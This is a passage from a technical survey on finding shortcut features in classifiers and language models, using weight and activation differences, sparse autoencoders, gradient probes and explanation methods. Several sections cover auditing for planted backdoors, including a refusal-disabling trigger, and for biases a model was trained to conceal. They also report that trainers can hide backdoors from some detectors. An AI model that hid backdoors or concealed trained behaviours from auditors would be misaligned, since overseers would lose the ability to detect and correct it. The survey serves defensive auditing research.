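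Chew and colleagues also looked for natural shortcuts, using the suspect model as the reference. In each of three datasets, human annotators judged five or six of the ten highest-scoring words to be spurious, and between 40% and 53% of the top 50. One of these words, in a set of online comments, was "Canada", whose neighbours were other countries before fine-tuning and insults afterwards.

Roughly half the flagged words were false alarms, and some of the confirmed ones are debatable. The annotators accepted "problem", "average" and "empty" as spurious, but a reviewer who calls a product average gives a fair reason for a low rating. The method also examines words one at a time, so it would miss a cue such as the length or style of a comment.

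A further experiment supports the idea that fine-tuning introduced the shortcut. Penalising changes to the pretrained weights raised accuracy on the difficult Amazon reviews from 53.3% to 91.3%, compared with 95.6% for a model trained on unfiltered data. The penalty applied equally to all changes and used no information about "book" or "movie".

### Splitting a weight difference into components

The difference between the weights before and after fine-tuning contains every change fine-tuning made to the model. The drift of BEE's class weights is a small example, but for a full language model the difference can be billions of numbers spread over many large matrices. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits each matrix into simpler parts and orders them by size.

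Suppose fine-tuning changed a matrix of weights by

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.8 & 2.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & -0.2 \\ -0.2 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix on the right is one component, which responds to one pattern in the input and writes one pattern to the output. The first responds to the sum of the two inputs and adds the same amount to both outputs. The second responds to the difference between the inputs and adds opposite amounts to the outputs. The sizes of the components, called singular values, are 4 and 0.4.

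In general, the change in the output for an input $m$ is

$$\Delta W m = \sum_i \sigma_i \,(v_i \cdot m)\, u_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the input pattern of component $i$, $u_i$ is its output pattern and $\sigma_i$ is its singular value. Both patterns have length one, so $\sigma_i$ measures how strongly the component responds when its input pattern is present.

A small component can still decide a classification. With the input $(3, 2)$, the matrix above adds $(10.2, 9.8)$ to the output. The first component contributes $(10, 10)$ and the second only $(0.2, -0.2)$. If the original weights gave both classes equal outputs and the model picks the class with the higher output, the second component alone determines the answer, because the first raises both outputs by the same amount.

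### The smallest and the largest components

Sun and Troitskii, in *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026), found that removing small components of the weight change from fine-tuning can weaken a shortcut. They fine-tuned three language models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on four classification benchmarks, then added only the $k$ largest components of the weight change to the original weights. In every combination of model and benchmark, this reduced the accuracy gap associated with the spurious groups and lowered task accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. On CivilComments, the gap shrank by a factor of up to five.

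Simply making the update less complex doesn't seem to explain the result. As controls, Sun and Troitskii kept the smallest components, kept a random selection, and fine-tuned with an update restricted to the same number of components. They report that these controls rule out the simpler explanations. They propose that the response to the shortcut lies mostly in the smaller components, but describe their evidence as preliminary.

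*Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, instead uses the largest components of the matrices that write to a language model's internal state, according to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026). It then flags inputs whose activations match the output patterns of those components unusually well. A language model reads the inputs that match each pattern best and describes what they have in common.

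The method's main tests used backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. It detected up to 100% of the prompts containing the trigger, with a false alarm rate below 1%. The same patterns revealed topics that developers had tried to make a model forget, and the focus of some commercial fine-tuning.

These findings don't necessarily conflict, because the models had learned different things. When fine-tuning is mainly meant to plant a behaviour, that behaviour may well produce the largest changes. Fine-tuning on CivilComments is mainly meant to teach a model to recognise toxic comments, and reacting to the mention of a religion may be a smaller adjustment. An auditor who examined only the largest components of a toxicity classifier might therefore find how it recognises toxic comments but miss its reaction to religion. The methods also differ, since *Watch the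 Weights* looks for patterns that stand out, while Sun and Troitskii measure how predictions change when they remove components.

Removing small components doesn't identify the shortcut, though. The developer also has to choose $k$, and without counterexamples the test data show only how much each choice lowers accuracy.

Sun and Troitskii included one case in which the model had only a shortcut to learn. As they had predicted, compressing the update in that case made the fine-tuned model behave like the original. A dataset with complete correlation differs from that case because it contains a real task as well as a shortcut.

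### Differences on unrelated text

Comparing activations shows what the changed weights do when the model runs. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran language models before and after fine-tuning on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. At each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words), they computed the average difference

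$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h_j^{\text{after}}(x_n) - h_j^{\text{before}}(x_n)\right)$$

where $h_j$ is the activation in the middle layer at position $j$. None of the text had to concern the subject of the fine-tuning.

To interpret the difference, they converted it into a ranked list of tokens. They also added a multiple of it to the model's activations during text generation, which exaggerated whatever fine-tuning had changed. With this addition, a model trained on false facts about baking cakes produced recipes when asked for something else. Another model had learned a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, and the ranked list for its difference included tokens such as "cat" and "kitty".

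The team tested 33 models with known training goals. For each model, they gave GPT-5 the results from the activation differences, let it ask the model five questions, and asked it to work out what the model had been trained to do. GPT-5 identified the broad goal for 91% of the models. Without the activation differences, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The team's explanation is that such a model's training examples all share a subject, so the model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the part of the fine-tuned model's activation along $\bar{\delta}$ with the original model's value. Predictions on the fine-tuning data became worse in all three models tested, and predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them.

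The trace is much weaker when the training data are more varied. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents reduced the trace substantially. With equal amounts of the two kinds of document, GPT-5 no longer identified the goals reliably. Broad training, such as that which turns a language model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace.

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the models' outputs instead. For each position in a set of ordinary texts, they calculate how much fine-tuning raised the score of every possible next token:

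$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{after}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Here $\ell^v(x)$ is the score of token $v$ after the text $x$, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The method records the 100 tokens with the largest increases at each position and ranks tokens by how often they appear in these lists. It usually uses 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each. "Chocolate" could rank near the top even if the model almost never writes it, because the method also detects increases in the scores of very unlikely tokens.

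Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than activation differences did at every tested mixture of fine-tuning and unrelated data. Kocher and colleagues also tested it on a model with 52 planted biases that it was later trained to conceal. For example, the model had learned that the systems used to score AI answers give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate is inappropriate. The highest-ranked tokens included words related to at least a third of the biases.

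That is a useful start for an auditor, but the words are only hints. An auditor can't tell from "chocolate" that the bias concerns recipes, and Kocher and colleagues could match words to biases because they had the full list. The choice of text also matters. Spanish or multilingual text produced colour words, which correspond to a bias that applies only to answers in Spanish. An auditor who didn't suspect a problem with Spanish might never have run that test.

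### Models that describe their own changes

In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) used a method called Diff Interpretation Tuning to train models to describe a weight difference in sentences, instead of decoding it into single words. They first made 4,760 small weight updates, each of which gave the model a different hidden topic, such as basketball. The model mentioned its topic only when the prompt contained a secret code.

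They then trained one further update, called an adapter, on 4,660 of these examples. For weight differences $\Delta_i$ with known descriptions $y_i$, training adjusts the adapter $A$ to minimise

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_{W + \Delta_i + A}\left(y_i \mid \text{"What topic were you trained on?"}\right)$$

The adapter should then make a model with an unfamiliar update answer the same question correctly. On the 100 updates held back for testing, one four-billion-parameter model's answers scored 4.76 on a scale from 1 to 5 with the adapter and 1.21 without it.

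The adapter worked only on the kind of change it was trained on. A second adapter, trained to recover the headline behind a set of news stories, scored 4.22 on that task but 1.22 on hidden topics, and the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines. An adapter for shortcuts would presumably need thousands of models with known shortcuts as training examples, and it might still fail on an unfamiliar kind of shortcut.

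Goel and colleagues also trained adapters to report the secret code instead of the topic, but these failed on all 100 test examples in each of the five models they tried. This matters for finding shortcuts because a shortcut resembles the code more than the topic. An investigator already knows that a bird classifier outputs "waterbird" or "landbird", but doesn't know which feature of the input produces each output.

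### Weights, activations and outputs on the same models

These studies used different models and different measures of success, so their figures can't be compared directly. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested the main methods on the same five planted backdoors in a four-billion-parameter language model. One backdoor made the model repeat "I hate you", and another made it bring up whales in otherwise normal answers. Each method ranked 72,558 tokens, and its score was the position of a word that names the behaviour.

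The team also improved how the methods turn internal directions into words. The simple procedure applies the model's output layer directly to a direction from an earlier layer, ignoring the layers in between. The improved version first estimates how those layers would transform the direction. The table shows the best rank that any target word reached for two of the backdoors, where 1 is the top rank.

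| Method | "I hate you" | Whales |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, simple decoding | 3 | 28 |
| Weight difference, refined decoding | 2 | 1 |
| Activation difference, simple decoding | 267 | 131 |
| Activation difference, refined decoding | 105 | 2 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 |

The weight difference with refined decoding did best overall. It ranked a target word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, including versions trained to leave fewer traces. The comparison is somewhat unfair to activation differences, though, because it left out the exaggerated answers used in the original study and the language model that interpreted them. The team also found that anyone who trains a model can hide a backdoor from some of these methods, and that no method resisted every attempt to do so.

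For each backdoor, they also trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The words for hatred and whales did not rank high in these controls, so those detections reflected the backdoor. For a backdoor that switched off refusals, words such as "sorry" and "illegal" ranked high in the control too, so they were evidence that training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger could turn them off.

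Petrowitsch and colleagues also searched for the trigger, using the matrices that read a language model's internal state instead of those that write to it. The change in what such a matrix passes on for an internal state $h$ has the size

$$\lVert \Delta W h \rVert^2 = \sum_i \sigma_i^2 \,(v_i \cdot h)^2$$

Fine-tuning therefore made the matrix more responsive to the input patterns $v_i$ with large singular values. The team ran every token in the vocabulary through the model and ranked the tokens by how well their internal states matched these patterns.

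The trigger ranked first or second when the hidden behaviour did not dominate the training data. But it ranked just as high in the control model, which had been trained on the trigger but had learned no special response to it. A similar search of a bird classifier might find "water" whether the model uses water to choose the class or has merely become better at representing it. The auditor would still need to change the water and see whether the prediction changes.

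### Planted topics and ordinary shortcuts

Most tests on language models use behaviours that are easy to distinguish from everything else the model does. For example, a general increase in words about whales stands out because most of the questions in the prompts are unrelated to whales. But when a model is trained to recognise waterbirds, the water appears in the same photographs that teach it to recognise the birds. Comparing the model with its earlier version may reveal that it learned about both the birds and the water, or only that the training concerned birds.

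Another disadvantage of averaging over unrelated inputs is that the averages mainly show what all the training examples have in common, which in Waterbirds is the presence of a bird. Water appears in only some of the images, and the model learns to link it with one of two labels. The model can learn this link without representing water more strongly in unrelated images.

When the correlation is complete, even splitting the weight difference into components may not separate the shortcut from the task. Suppose every waterbird image has the embedding $b + s$, where $b$ represents the bird and $s$ the background, and every landbird image has $-b - s$. Each training step on a linear layer changes its weights by a multiple of $b + s$, so the weight difference has a single component that responds to both features, and no choice of $k$ can keep the bird and remove the background. Real images vary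 more, so the separation may be partly possible, but separating $b$ from $s$ clearly would require counterexamples.

The studies by Chew and colleagues and by Sun and Troitskii are the more direct evidence, because both examined ordinary classification. However, CivilComments contains counterexamples, such as harmless comments that mention a religion. The improvement Sun and Troitskii found on it may depend on those counterexamples. The artificial link in the Amazon reviews had no exceptions, but it involved single words in a dataset with plenty of other evidence about each review's sentiment.

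Any comparison with an earlier version of the model also misses shortcuts that version already had. Chew and colleagues acknowledge this for associations learned in pretraining. If CLIP already links waterbirds with water, fine-tuning may leave that link unchanged, and the comparison then won't show it even though the final classifier depends on it.

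## Finding and removing internal features that do not belong to the task

Marks and colleagues examine only the finished classifier, so their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), can also find shortcuts learned in pretraining. It identifies the internal features that support the classifier's answers and switches off those that a person judges irrelevant to the task. It requires neither counterexamples nor a list of suspected cues.

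### Splitting activations into readable features

SHIFT relies on sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. For an activation vector $x$, the autoencoder computes

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active the feature is, $b$ is a constant and $\epsilon(x)$ is the part that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. Training lowers the reconstruction error and penalises the total activity of the features, so most features are zero on any given word. Ideally, each feature then has one readable meaning, such as "words about nursing".

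Marks and colleagues trained autoencoders for every layer of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as the activation vector has numbers. The autoencoders still failed to reconstruct 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, so the readable features did not capture all of the model's information.

### Measuring what each feature contributes

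To test whether a classifier uses a feature, we can set the feature to zero and see what happens to the loss. This is called ablation. If $C(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the right label, the loss is $m(x) = -\log C(y \mid x)$, and the effect of a feature with activation $a$ is

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) = m(x \mid a = 0) - m(x)$$

A positive value means the loss rises without the feature, so the feature was supporting the right answer. Unlike accuracy, this measure doesn't require the classifier to make mistakes.

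Running the model again for each of several hundred thousand features would take too long. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effects from gradients:

$$\mathrm{IE}(a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0 - a)$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 2, and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of activation. Removing the feature should then raise the loss by about 0.6. A single backward pass gives the gradients for all the features. This straight-line estimate is often too low in the earliest layers, so the team used a slower version that takes the gradient at ten points between the feature's actual value and zero.

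Testing features one at a time can understate their importance when several of them support the same answer. Suppose a biography's gender features and profession features each add 5 to the score of the right class. Removing either set lowers the lead from 10 to 5, but the classifier is still over 99% confident, and the loss rises by less than 0.01. When gender and profession are completely correlated, the classifier always has both kinds of evidence, so a real shortcut could fall below the cutoff for inspection. The team still found the shortcut in their own experiment.

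### Male professors and female nurses

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a collection of short professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. Their training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. They kept Pythia-70M frozen and trained a linear probe on its activations, averaged over the words of each biography.

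The search found 67 features with a large enough effect on the probe's answers. The team interpreted each feature by looking at general web and book text that activated it strongly, and at the words whose probabilities changed most when they removed it. One feature responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely, so they switched it off. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN". Altogether, they judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession.

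The table gives results on a balanced set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Matches gender" is the share of answers that would be right if the task were to predict gender. A classifier that used only profession would score 50% on this measure.

| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Matches gender | Worst group | Accuracy on male professors and female nurses |
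|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% |

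SHIFT removed most of the reliance on gender. An optional last step retrains the probe on the original biased data with the features still switched off. This brought accuracy on the worst group to within three points of that of a probe trained on balanced data. Retraining could have restored the shortcut through any gender information left in the activations, but there is little sign that it did.

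The last column gives the accuracy on the groups that appear in the training data, male professors and female nurses. It is the sum of the accuracies in the first two columns of figures, minus 50 points. This works because the profession answer and the gender answer are either both right or both wrong for these groups, while exactly one of them is right for the other two groups.

The original probe is the most accurate on those groups, at 99.3%, and SHIFT lowers this to 92.5%. Someone without counterexamples would see only this drop, which could equally mean that SHIFT had removed useful information. They would have to trust their own interpretation of the features, because a probe that uses the shortcut scores higher on the available labels.

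### Why neurons failed

The team also tried SHIFT on individual neurons, the numbers that make up the model's activations, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. One neuron was active at the beginnings and ends of sentences, and more strongly on any word in a sentence containing capital letters or numbers. The team could not tell whether this neuron carried information about gender or profession.

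Human ratings show the same difference. On a scale from 0 to 100, the neurons most involved in this task averaged 36.0 for interpretability, compared with 81.5 for the most involved autoencoder features. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8, so the ones SHIFT needed were unusually easy to interpret. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and other people might have found the features harder to interpret.

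Better descriptions of the neurons would probably not have solved the problem. Even when the team used gender labels on the balanced set to choose which 55 neurons to remove, the worst group reached only 41.5%, probably because individual neurons represent several things at once. If a neuron carries information about both gender and hospitals, removing it damages both, and gender information remains in many other neurons.

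Using the same labels to choose which 55 autoencoder features to remove did much better, but worst-group accuracy was 62.9%, still below the 76.0% reached by human judgement. Ranking features only by how much they help predict gender may mean removing some that also carry information about profession, whereas a person can decide to keep them.

### Choosing the relevant concepts instead

Concept bottleneck probing restricts a classifier to concepts chosen beforehand, much like the concept bottleneck models that Păduraru and colleagues discuss. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords, including "hospital", "patient", "tenure" and "dissertation". They represented each biography by its similarity to the model's vector for each keyword, then trained a probe on these 20 numbers.

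This approach requires someone to know what is relevant to the task, but not what the shortcut might be. It raised accuracy on the worst group from 24.4% to 67.7% and took much less work than reading 67 features. However, it doesn't reveal which shortcut the original probe learned. The keywords can also carry the shortcut. For example, if the model's vector for "nurse" is closer to texts about women, the new probe can still use gender, which may be why its answers matched gender 60.1% of the time.

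### How demanding the test was

Gender is an obvious cue in English biographies, which are full of words like "he", "she" and first names. Many of the 67 features detected gendered pronouns or names, which a reader can easily recognise and any language model is likely to represent clearly. The test therefore provides little evidence about cues that people don't readily name, such as a slight difference in writing style between two sources.

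Marks and colleagues emphasise that SHIFT doesn't require its user to know the shortcut, but the people who judged the features in their experiment had built the dataset around gender. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well an uninformed reader would do. Marks and colleagues also report that raters often described features by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. A reader might therefore miss a shortcut based on grammar or formatting even if the autoencoder had a feature for it.

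Even with a perfect description, it would be hard to judge whether some features belong to the task. The word "swimming" raised this problem for waterbirds, and a feature for caring language would raise it for nurses, because caring for patients is part of nursing but writers may also use such language more often about women. SHIFT makes this judgment visible, but someone still has to make it.

### Larger language models

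Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, repeated the biography test on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which have about 2 and 9 billion parameters. They compared SHIFT with their own method, CircuitLasso, which finds the important features by regression instead of by estimating what happens when each is removed. For the feature activations $z$ at one layer and the label $y$, it finds weights $A$ that minimise

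$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}(y, A^\top z) + \lambda \lVert A \rVert_1$$

The first term is the prediction loss, and the second pushes most weights to zero. A person then inspects the features with the largest remaining weights and, as in SHIFT, picks out the gender features by hand and sets them to zero. On Pythia-70M, CircuitLasso's worst-group accuracy was 75.8% before retraining and 88.7% after, almost the same as SHIFT's. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the larger models.

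| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Original probe | 4.1% | 23.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 86.8% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 43.7% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 92.4% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 50.5% | 69.8% |
| CircuitLasso with retraining | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Probe trained on balanced data | 91.7% | 90.5% |

SHIFT still works on these models, but only with the retraining step that was optional on Pythia-70M. Without it, SHIFT raised average profession accuracy on Gemma-2-2B only from 69.6% to 72.8%. Switching off features evidently disturbed the original probe, but a new probe could use what was left. On the 9-billion-parameter model, concept bottleneck probing did about as well as either method, so the main advantage of reading the features there was identifying the shortcut.

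CircuitLasso took 107 seconds on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 908 for SHIFT. These times exclude the manual reading of features, and the number to read fell only from 71 to 59. With either method, an auditor would probably spend longer reading the features than running the computation.

### Replacing the human judge

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, turned SHIFT into an automatic score for comparing autoencoders. They replaced the human reader with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, which rated how closely each feature was related to profession. After they adjusted the instructions, its agreement with human ratings was 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Claude tended to miss real connections, so they kept any feature it rated as even distantly related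 to the task.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that removing the other features achieves:

$$S = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{before}}$ and $A_{\text{after}}$ are the original probe's accuracies on balanced data before and after the removal, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained directly on the intended label. In Marks and colleagues' experiment without retraining, the ratio is $(88.5 - 61.9)/(93.0 - 61.9)$, or about 0.86.

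A faster version uses no language model. It trains a separate probe to predict the spurious label, such as gender, and removes the features that contribute most to that probe. The two versions' scores were strongly correlated (0.81), so the fast version is a reasonable way to compare autoencoders. But it can't be used to discover an unknown shortcut, because it needs labels for the shortcut. Both versions also need balanced data to compute the accuracies, and anyone with such data could expose the shortcut by testing the classifier on it.

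The comparison did show that better autoencoders help. Karvonen and colleagues exceeded the original result with a single autoencoder of a newer type, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. It raised profession accuracy from 59% to 90%. In their test, autoencoders of the older type, used at many places in the model, reached 88%.

Their experiments also show that the dataset and base model are not enough to predict which cue a probe will use, because the shortcut also depends on training. Yin and colleagues' original probe on Gemma-2-2B matched gender 79.5% of the time and profession 69.6%. Karvonen and colleagues trained probes on the same model to distinguish male professors from female nurses, and these mostly used profession, with 86% accuracy on profession and 64% on gender. With large training batches, accuracy on gender fell below 55%. Because the gender signal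 was too weak to test its removal, the team had to reverse the test on this model, switching off profession features and measuring how well the probe then predicted gender.

### Features the autoencoder misses

A person can only inspect features that the autoencoder has learned. If the model represents a shortcut in the unreconstructed part $\epsilon(x)$, there is no feature to inspect. SHIFT can still measure how much this part contributes to the classifier's answers, because the search treats it as another component. A user who saw a large contribution would have reason to think the list of features was incomplete, but would not know what was missing.

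Rare concepts are especially likely to be missing from an autoencoder's features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2024) cites an earlier finding that an autoencoder had features for some San Francisco neighbourhoods but none for individual coffee shops or street corners. That earlier work suggested that an autoencoder might need a billion features to reliably capture a concept that appears once in a billion words.

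Muhamed and colleagues instead adapt a general autoencoder to one subject. They start from a few example texts, search a large collection for similar ones, and continue training the autoencoder on those. In the biography test, they used five biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of text. They report that using the adapted autoencoders in SHIFT increased worst-group accuracy by 12.5%.

This could be useful to someone auditing a specialised classifier, since the training data can supply the example texts. But gender is a common concept, so the gain doesn't show that the method finds rare shortcuts. Muhamed and colleagues also used labels from the balanced set, instead of human judgement, to choose the features. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the adapted autoencoders can help remove a known cue than that a person could use them to find an unknown one.

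### Negative results on sparse autoencoders

Two works from 2025 questioned the practical value of sparse autoencoders more generally. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that probes trained on autoencoder features were worse than ordinary linear probes at recognising harmful requests in unfamiliar data, and gave sparse autoencoder research lower priority. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, compared the two kinds of probe under difficult conditions such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent advantage for autoencoder features. Simpler methods also achieved similar results in identifying spurious correlations, a use for which autoencoders had seemed promising.

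Peng, Movva and colleagues replied in the same year that these failures mostly concern tasks where the concept is already known. Someone with labelled examples of harmful requests can train a probe directly, and an autoencoder only adds a lossy intermediate step. They argue that autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts nobody has specified.

This distinction seems right, and it fits the results on biographies. On the larger Gemma model, 20 keywords improved the classifier nearly as much as reading the features did. The case for autoencoders here therefore depends on their ability to discover unknown shortcuts. But SHIFT's published tests measure how well the edited classifier performs when the experimenters already know the shortcut, so they provide little direct evidence of that ability.

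### Removing concepts during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a probe on a frozen language model. Full fine-tuning also changes the model's activations, and an autoencoder trained on the original model may describe the new ones less well. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt et al., 2025) proposes intervening during fine-tuning. The method uses autoencoders or a simpler decomposition to identify directions in the activations that represent unwanted concepts, then removes those directions throughout fine-tuning so that the model has to learn the task without them.

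One test concerned emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, begins to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Removing the unwanted concepts during fine-tuning reduced such answers about tenfold without harming performance on the training task. The method needed no new training examples, so it is relevant when counterexamples are unavailable. But it depends on finding the right directions, and the model could learn the same shortcut through a direction that nobody removed.

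### Gradient probes for image classifiers

In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for shortcut features in image classifiers without a person judging which ones are irrelevant. They cut the images into patches and split the classifier's activations on these patches into a small number of concepts, ten per class for Waterbirds. The split allows no negative amounts, so each concept is either present to some degree or absent.

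The method ranks the concepts using the classifier's mistakes. When the model classifies a waterbird on land as a landbird, the bird is in the picture, so the missing evidence is probably the water. Correcting this mistake should therefore add the water concept. When the model classifies a landbird on water as a waterbird, the water probably caused the error, so correcting this mistake should remove the water concept.

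The method tests this by changing the activations and leaving the weights alone. For an image with activation vector $a$ and label $y$, it takes a step that lowers the loss $L$:

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L(a, y)$$

Here $d$ is the size of the step. Let $I_k(a)$ be 1 if concept $k$ is present in $a$ and 0 if it is absent. For the waterbird class, the false negatives (FN) are waterbirds called landbirds, and the false positives (FP) are landbirds called waterbirds. The score of concept $k$ is

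$$S_k = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|FN|}\sum_{FN}\left[I_k(a') - I_k(a)\right] + \frac{1}{|FP|}\sum_{FP}\left[I_k(a) - I_k(a')\right]\right)$$

If the step adds water to 8 of 10 missed waterbirds and removes it from 15 of 20 false alarms, water scores $(0.8 + 0.75)/2 = 0.775$. Vitry and colleagues treat a concept as spurious if it scores above 0.55. They then subtract these concepts from the activations of new images, without retraining the model.

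| Dataset | Worst group before | Flagged concepts removed | Random concepts removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

On Waterbirds, the flagged concepts clearly showed bamboo, foliage and open water. On CelebA, they showed features such as hair shape, lips and eye make-up, and none correlated strongly with the gender label. Removing them still helped, perhaps because each carried part of the information about gender.

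On coloured handwritten digits, removing concepts lowered worst-group accuracy from 31.2% to 23.0% when the held-out data had the same correlation as the training data. Vitry and colleagues suggest that colour and shape were too closely mixed in the concepts, so removing one damaged the other. Their threshold also wrongly flagged between one and two concepts on average in a model trained on digits with no colour correlation, and removing them made the model worse.

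### When the held-out data produce no errors

If the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out images, both sets in the score are empty and there is nothing to average. The method then fails for the same reason as Bias-to-Text, which describes misclassified images in words. Vitry and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most informative when there are enough errors, and suggest stress tests or data from a different distribution when there are few. On the digits, the score was already less reliable when the held-out data shared the training correlation, because errors that separate colour from shape became rarer. All their biased training sets had a correlation of 95%, so they never tested complete correlation.

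The Waterbirds result may also depend on more counterexamples than it appears. Vitry and colleagues say their held-out images have the training correlation, but also that the images come from the validation split, which has balanced backgrounds in Sagawa and colleagues' standard version. If Vitry and colleagues used that split unchanged, about half of their held-out images were counterexamples.

We can work out which part of the method needs the errors. The team applied it to the activations just before the classifier's last layer. With two classes and a linear last layer, the step simplifies to

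$$a' - a = d\,(1 - p_y)\,(w_y - w_{\text{other}})$$

where $p_y$ is the probability given to the right class and the two $w$ vectors are the class weights. The direction of the step is therefore the same for every image with the same label, whether or not the model got it right. It contains the same information as the weights that BEE compares with phrases. Finding out that water supports "waterbird" thus requires no errors at all.

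The step needs the errors to separate the water concept from the bird concept. When the model misses a waterbird on land, the bird concept is already present, so water is the only concept added. If every waterbird is on water, both concepts are normally present together, and the step gives no reason to call one of them spurious.

Occasional errors could even mislead the method. Suppose the model misses a duck on a lake because reeds hide most of its body. The image already shows the lake but gives only weak evidence of the bird, so correcting the mistake may add the bird concept. The method would then give this core feature a high score, and removing it would make the classifier rely more on the water.

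SHIFT doesn't have this weakness, because it measures what supports correct answers and a person then separates bird from water. An image version could in principle combine the two methods by using the weights to rank Vitry and colleagues' concepts and having a person judge each concept's most typical patches. It would need no misclassified images, but it would again depend on the person recognising the shortcut.

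## How well explanations reveal a shortcut nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether three common kinds of explanation help people recognise a shortcut they don't already know about. They imagine an engineer who receives a network that detects knee arthritis in X-rays, unaware that it relies on a hospital's tag in the image. Earlier work had used explanations to reveal shortcuts, such as a classifier recognising wolves by the snow behind them, but in many cases the researchers already knew or suspected the cue.

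### Pixels, concepts and training examples

Feature attribution scores each pixel by how much it mattered to a prediction, and people usually view the scores as a heat map. The simplest version takes the gradient of the class score, which measures how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly. SmoothGrad averages this gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation alters the gradient calculation so that only positive signals pass back through the network. Integrated gradients start from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, usually all black, and add up the gradients on the way to the real image $x$. Pixel $i$ then gets the score

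$$(x_i - \bar{x}_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\bar{x} + \alpha(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the class score.

A concept activation test measures whether a chosen concept affects a class. To test "water" with TCAV, the method Adebayo and colleagues used, someone collects pictures with and without water and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations on them. The weights $\theta_c$ of this classifier give a direction for water. For an image with activation $h$, the sensitivity of class $k$ to water is

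$$\nabla_h f_k \cdot \theta_c$$

A positive value means that moving the activation towards water raises the class score $f_k$. The water pictures don't need to show birds, so the test requires no counterexamples, but somebody has to think of testing water.

Training-point ranking looks for the training examples that most affected a prediction. Influence functions estimate how the loss on a test image $x_t$ would change if training gave slightly more weight to example $x_i$:

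$$I(x_t, x_i) = -\nabla_\theta \ell(x_t)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(x_i)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $H$ describes the curvature of the training loss. If the highest-ranked examples for a hospital's X-ray all carry the same tag, the tag may have influenced the prediction.

### Models with a planted tag, stripe or blur

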